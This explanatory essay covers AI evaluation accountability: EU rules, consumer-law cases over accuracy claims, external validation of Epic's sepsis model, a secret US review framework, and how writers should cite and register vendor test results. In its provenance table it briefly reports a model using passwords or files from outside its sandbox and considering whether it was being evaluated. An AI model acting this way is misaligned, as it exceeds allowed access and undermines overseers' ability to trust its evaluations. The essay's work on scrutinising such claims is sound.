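The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models. A developer that signs this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining what risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. It must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

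The AI Office sees much more than the public, which may get only a summary. That is reasonable if the office has enough skilled staff to question what it receives. If it doesn't, the reports could go unread while companies truthfully advertise that they have submitted them.

Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It must still comply with the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

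### Suing over accuracy claims

Ordinary consumer law covers many of the claims that the safety laws leave out. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The agency alleged that the tool was less accurate on general text than Workado advertised, because the company had developed it for academic writing. Under the settlement, Workado can't advertise its products' accuracy without reliable evidence.

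In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The state attorney general alleged that the company had advertised a misleadingly low rate of "hallucinations", statements that the AI makes up. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertises such a rate, it will explain what the rate means and how it was calculated.

A company that has done the calculation properly can meet that requirement with almost no extra work. The requirement would also have helped readers of many of the benchmark tables and press releases used to support larger claims. A hospital that knows how a vendor defines a hallucination can count the hallucinations in a sample of summaries.

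Lawsuits usually come after customers have bought the product, though, and someone has to test the product before an agency has a case. An agency that loses a few cases against large companies may stick to small ones. Lawsuits also risk punishing honest error, since a company might publish a figure that looked sound at the time. A fair way to tell honest error from deception is to ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

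### Trying the system before buying it

Buyers can act before a regulator does. Epic, a large American maker of medical-records software, sold hospitals a model that estimated which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals across the country used it before outsiders had published much about how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's own documents gave figures between 76% and 83%.

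| At the alert level Wong and colleagues tested | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays that set off an alert | 6,971 |
| Stays with sepsis that set off an alert | 843 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight patients for each case it caught. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the alert level would have changed the figures in the table, since a hospital could have caught more cases by accepting more false alarms. But the alert level doesn't affect how well the model ranks patients, so it can't explain the 63%.

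In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) later tested Epic's model at the same university. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted just the predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and such predictions are little use to a doctor who doesn't suspect it yet.

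A weak predictor can still be useful. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the Epic model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for others. Patients whose alerts were sent got antibiotics sooner, though the pharmacists' involvement may partly explain this. Buyers should therefore measure what happens to patients as well as the model's accuracy, and choose the measure before they see the results, as registered trials do.

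A basic check doesn't have to be large. A hospital needs roughly 85 sepsis cases to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share a model catches. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, that means the records of about 1,300 stays. A small hospital may not have anyone who can do the analysis, so it would make sense for several hospitals to share the work. They would need contracts that let them publish what they find. Hospitals can't learn much about rare disasters from a local trial, because 1,300 stays may not include one.

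Governments buy enough AI to make checks on vendor claims normal. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) proposes that US agencies require evidence with each system they buy, stating what the vendor checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. Taylor bases the proposal on FIPS 140, a federal standard for encryption products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked products against it since 1995. Taylor runs an AI company and might gain from certain requirements. Heavy paperwork could also shut out small vendors, which is a reason to start with a few purchases, as Taylor suggests.

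### Public tests and secret ones

Taylor also wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to publish some of its tests and results while keeping others classified. Taylor helped set up the federal testing effort in 2023 and says it was a mistake not to place teams inside and alongside the leading companies, though the effort had neither the money nor the access to do so. The admission is believable because it reflects badly on Taylor's own work. But embedded testers might become too friendly with the engineers they work beside. Taylor makes a similar complaint about a rival plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that the AI companies would fund.

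One objection to public tests is that they show attackers and developers what to prepare for. Taylor answers that governments publish the encryption methods that protect their own systems, and that people trust those methods because anyone can examine them. The comparison is only partly right. An encryption method can be public because the key stays secret, but an AI test's questions are more like the key, since publishing them risks contamination. Testers could publish the method, scoring rule and pass mark but keep the questions secret.

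The US government has not published its current framework for reviewing powerful models before release, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House showed it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for its publication. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public doesn't know which models it covers.

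Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text of the government's AI testing framework in August and sued for it on 1 September. The group argues that the government is choosing which companies may release products without any oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In late October it refused to release anything more, despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

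Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the government kept back:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a seven-page draft order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 letters and emails, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early

The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, because the lists of partners come from the companies' customer lists. Those are decent reasons to withhold customers' names and the details of a hacking test, but weaker reasons to withhold the general criteria. If the White House has already shown the leading companies the framework, secrecy can't stop them from preparing for the review, and it mainly keeps the framework from researchers who might find a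 flaw in it.

The method of the Federal Trade Commission's tar test was public, so scientists could eventually work out why it misled smokers. If the new framework has a similar flaw, outsiders can't find it. A company could also tell customers that its model had been through a government review, and they couldn't know how long the review had lasted.

Critics of the June order disagree about what else is wrong with it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers its structure workable but thinks it should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Making the framework mandatory while it is still secret would answer Olaizola Rosenblat's criticism but make the problem Heath describes worse. The government could publish the criteria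 first, but it told Protect Democracy that it couldn't reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

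## How should researchers and journalists cite vendor claims?

Researchers and journalists can't make a company release its test results, but they control how they word its claims. Later writers often copy that wording without looking at the source.

### Tracing one number

Take the Miami Herald's passage on Fable 5's new jailbreak filter, which gave the figure of more than 99% without naming Anthropic. A writer who wants to cite the figure should take these steps:

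1. Find the first source, which here is Anthropic's post of 30 June. If the trail ends at a page that gives no source, as it did for the "34% more likely" statistic, leave the number out.
2. Record the model, the settings and the date. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the new filter against a single technique.
3. Find out who ran the test, who paid for it and who supplied the model. In this case Anthropic measured its own product.
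4. Look for a rerun. Government testers examined the new safeguards, but the fullest public account of their conclusions comes from Anthropic.
5. Write a sentence that is no broader than the test.

An accurate citation would be, "Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a new filter on Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique, found by researchers at Amazon, in more than 99% of its own tests." Writing "Fable 5's safeguards now stop 99% of jailbreaks" would be overconfident, because that claim covers every technique an attacker might try and Anthropic's figure covers only one.

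### Four grades of provenance

The wording should also depend on who has had a chance to catch a mistake. Four grades cover most claims about AI.

| Grade | Who could have caught a mistake | A real claim | How to word it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, proved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | As a plain fact |
| Repeated | Testers who didn't need the vendor's help | Developers' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI largely reproduced | As a fact about the test, naming the independent tester |
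| Access-based | Outsiders whom the vendor let in | Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one AISI test | With the tester's name and the kind of access |
| Vendor-only | The vendor's own staff | Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | "Anthropic reported that..." |

The claims in a single announcement can differ in how well readers can check them. DeepMind published AlphaProof's proofs in Lean, a language with a program that checks every step, so anyone can confirm them. People had translated the problems into Lean, and a careful reader can compare the translations with the originals. But DeepMind also said that some of the problems took the system up to three days, and the only evidence for that is the company's statement.

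Hedging an open claim misleads readers too. The sentence "Google DeepMind claims that its AI may have solved three Olympiad problems, but the result is self-reported" suggests doubt about proofs that anyone can confirm by running Lean. The corrected version is "AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad." *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, a guide by the AI evaluation researchers of the EvalEval Coalition, recommends adding "self-reported, not independently verified" where all the results in a category come from the developer. That is good advice for benchmark scores, but applying it to a machine-checked proof would create unwarranted doubt.

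The grades don't measure how likely a claim is to be true, or how much it matters. A vendor-only admission of a serious flaw deserves more belief than a vendor-only reassurance. Cigarette tar yields would have earned the "repeated" grade, yet they misled smokers. When a rerun contradicts the vendor, as the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model did, the writer should give both figures.

### A checklist for papers

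Writers can only record a model's version and settings if the people who tested it published them. Gringras and Salahshoor, who found that academic papers often test outdated models, wrote the VERSIO-AI checklist to get that information into print. It has 13 items, covering such things as the date of the test, the tools the model could use, the wording of the instructions and the number of runs. Three of the items form a core:

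- the exact model version, as the provider names it
- the level of ability the paper makes claims about, such as the best available AI or a cheap model in everyday use
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one

Researchers can cover the core in about two sentences, such as "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. Our conclusions apply to small, inexpensive models." If they presented their results as showing what the best AI can do, they would fail the second item.

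Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any applicable core item. However, under their separate specification and journal template, journals would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date, and they haven't reconciled the two rules. An editor could require all four items, since a date adds only a few words.

Similar lists exist for other purposes, such as STREAM for tests of chemical and biological danger. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests.

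### Looking up who reported a score

A reporter on deadline who needs to find out quickly whether anyone has repeated a result can check the public database described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). It gathers scores from leaderboards, papers and company reports, and in June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Each entry shows whether the score was reported by the model's developer (first-party) or by someone else (third-party). It also shows which test settings are missing, how well documented the benchmark is, and whether other reports of the same score agree.

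The database also records the metric, benchmark and source behind a score. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A writer who checks this can avoid comparing the score with another model's score on a different set of MATH problems.

People who look for a rerun usually won't find one, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be noise, because the threshold doesn't allow for chance and many benchmarks are short.

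A third-party label doesn't establish independence, because the database relies on what evaluators report about their relationship with the developer, and the label doesn't show who paid for the test. A writer who finds a third-party score still has to work out whether it is repeated or access-based.

A blank entry can't show what a developer intended, because the developer may have published the setting in a document that the database's software didn't pick up. Calling an undisclosed detail "a claim deliberately not made", as the coalition's guide for journalists does, therefore goes too far. The same guide gives better advice elsewhere, which is to write that no evaluation "was reported" instead of treating the blank as a failure.

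The coalition also tells writers to cite the date of the version they used, which matters because the figures on its own website differ between versions. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* states that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of the test setup. The coalition's later summary of the database, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports that 78% have something missing, which leaves 22% complete. The database more than doubled in size in between, so the change may not mean that developers became more open. Anyone who cites either percentage without a date will confuse readers who look it up.

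### Saving copies and disclosing ties

Companies publish most system cards and launch tables only on their own websites, where they can change them. OpenAI altered five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement, and Anthropic changed a risk rating in the summary of its Mythos 5 card 16 days after publication. Anthropic listed its change, but writers can't count on companies to do that. Writers are safest if they save the page in a public archive the day they read it and cite both the archived copy and the original. A copy on the writer's own computer helps, but readers can't check it.

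Saving a web page about a model doesn't preserve the model itself. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that providers may update a model without changing its name, and encourages researchers who use such models to keep complete records of their prompts and the model's responses. Once a company has withdrawn a model, those records may be the only way to check a published result.

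Writers should also disclose their own ties. A researcher can state who paid for the work, who supplied the model or free computing time, and whether the vendor could read or change the text before publication. A journalist who tried a model before its release can mention who arranged the access. Reuel and colleagues disclose that one senior author receives support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. Readers can bear this in mind when they see how the researchers treat those companies' models, but it is no reason to dismiss the database.

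Some details should stay private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators be open about methods, configurations and uncertainty but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. A researcher can still say that details are missing and why.

### Making a correction travel

A writer who repeated a false claim should correct it where people will find it. The correction should include the wrong figure, because people will search for it. MIT Sloan's note about its ransomware paper, which left the number out, could have read: "An earlier version of this article said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The study counted every attack by gangs the researchers believed used AI."

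Correcting the cited source also helps. In 2017 *The New England Journal of Medicine* added a note to the online version of Porter and Jick's letter on addiction, warning that other authors had cited it uncritically. Anyone who follows the reference now sees the note, but authors can still miss it by copying the citation from another article.

Writers can use search engines and citation indexes to find many of the articles that cite a claim, and emailing a correction to each author or editor takes little time. Some will ignore it, as medical journals often did when Goldacre's team sent them corrections. Databases can pass on a correction more reliably. Every record in Evaluation Cards has a link for reporting errors, and the EvalEval Coalition keeps dated versions instead of overwriting old ones, so researchers can tell whether they relied on a bad number.

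### Registering a test before running it

Careful citation can't recover results that a company never published. AI testers could make such gaps visible by registering their tests in advance, as drug researchers do.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a procedure for this. Evaluators first decide what they want to learn, then choose their tests and their analysis, and then file the plan in a repository that records the date. Only after that do they collect data. The final report lists every departure from the plan. A company's plan for a new model would need to cover at least the following:

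- every benchmark it will run, and which results it will publish
- how many candidate versions of the model it will test, and how it will choose between them
- the harness, the exact instructions, the number of attempts and the computing budget
- which competitors it will include, and with what settings
- when testing will stop

The last item matters because a company that can keep trying new sets of tasks will usually get a win to announce. Against an equally good rival, it would have a 97% chance of at least one win in five tries.

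Choosing the settings gives testers even more freedom. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, instructions and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect, so a researcher could have published almost any conclusion by choosing which combination to report.

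Some economists see little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can quietly try hundreds of versions. The economists' objection is somewhat persuasive for public models, since critics can run their own versions just as cheaply. It is much weaker for a vendor's tests of an unreleased model, which nobody else can repeat.

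Fast releases make registration harder than it is in medicine. A drug stays the same throughout a trial that may last years, but a company may change its model until shortly before release, after testing it many times. Carro and colleagues suggest that the company name in advance which tests will guide development and which it will save for the finished model. Vaccaro would also allow plans with conditions, such as switching to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right.

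Outside researchers can benefit from fast model releases. Researchers who use language models to label data might adjust the instructions until they get the answer they want. To reduce this risk, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the full procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

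In one of their two trials, Thomas and colleagues had models judge whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so any substantial share of "AI" answers had to be false. When a set of instructions produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases. In the other trial, which compared food diaries, the figure was 72.7%. About a quarter of the false findings therefore remained. When all the models came from one company, changing models stopped fewer false findings, but still at least half. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own study, and six of the seven misleading setups stopped working on the first eligible model released afterwards.

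This method wouldn't transfer easily to vendors because, unlike outside researchers, they can change the next model to suit the test. A vendor that registers its benchmarks early may then train for them, so someone else would need to hold the test questions.

Registration also can't make a bad test good. As *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* acknowledges, it offers no guarantee of better construct validity.

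No one in AI has the power that medical editors and the FDA used to make registration work. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues didn't require registration, and product announcements don't pass through those venues. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, and in June 2026 it was empty for every benchmark. Some tests may be registered without appearing there, since Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by AISI that it registers tests. Companies that worry about revealing a product or a dangerous test could file a plan privately with a regulator and publish it later.

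### Do checklists change what people do?

Experience in medicine suggests that a checklist has only a modest effect unless someone enforces it. The journals in Goldacre's study had endorsed a reporting guideline but published many trials that departed from it. Legal duties to post results seem to have worked better.

In psychology, registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones, according to research that Vaccaro cites. This difference would be expected if registration reduced selective reporting. But researchers who choose to register may already be more careful, so the difference doesn't show how much effect registration itself has.

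In AI, most of the evidence is about what researchers leave out when they aren't required to report it. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 leading-journal papers on medical uses of language models.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% |
| Date of the test | 50.9% |
| Exact instructions | 49.1% |
| How they handled randomness in the answers | 15.1% |
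| Whether the model could search the web | 6.3% |

Researchers almost always named the model but rarely mentioned web access, even though a model that can search may find the answers online. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) separately audited 55 papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% lacked controls for randomness.

Reporting had improved a little before Gringras and Salahshoor released the VERSIO-AI checklist. In their sample, the share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in early 2026. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028, but accept that a before-and-after comparison won't show whether the checklist caused any change.

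Public scoring hasn't reliably made companies more open either. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 between its two latest editions, although the later edition used new indicators and added companies.

An editor who wants the VERSIO-AI core in every paper would therefore do better to make it a required field in the submission form than to recommend it in the journal's guidelines. Authors can fill it in within minutes, and reviewers can check it against the methods section.
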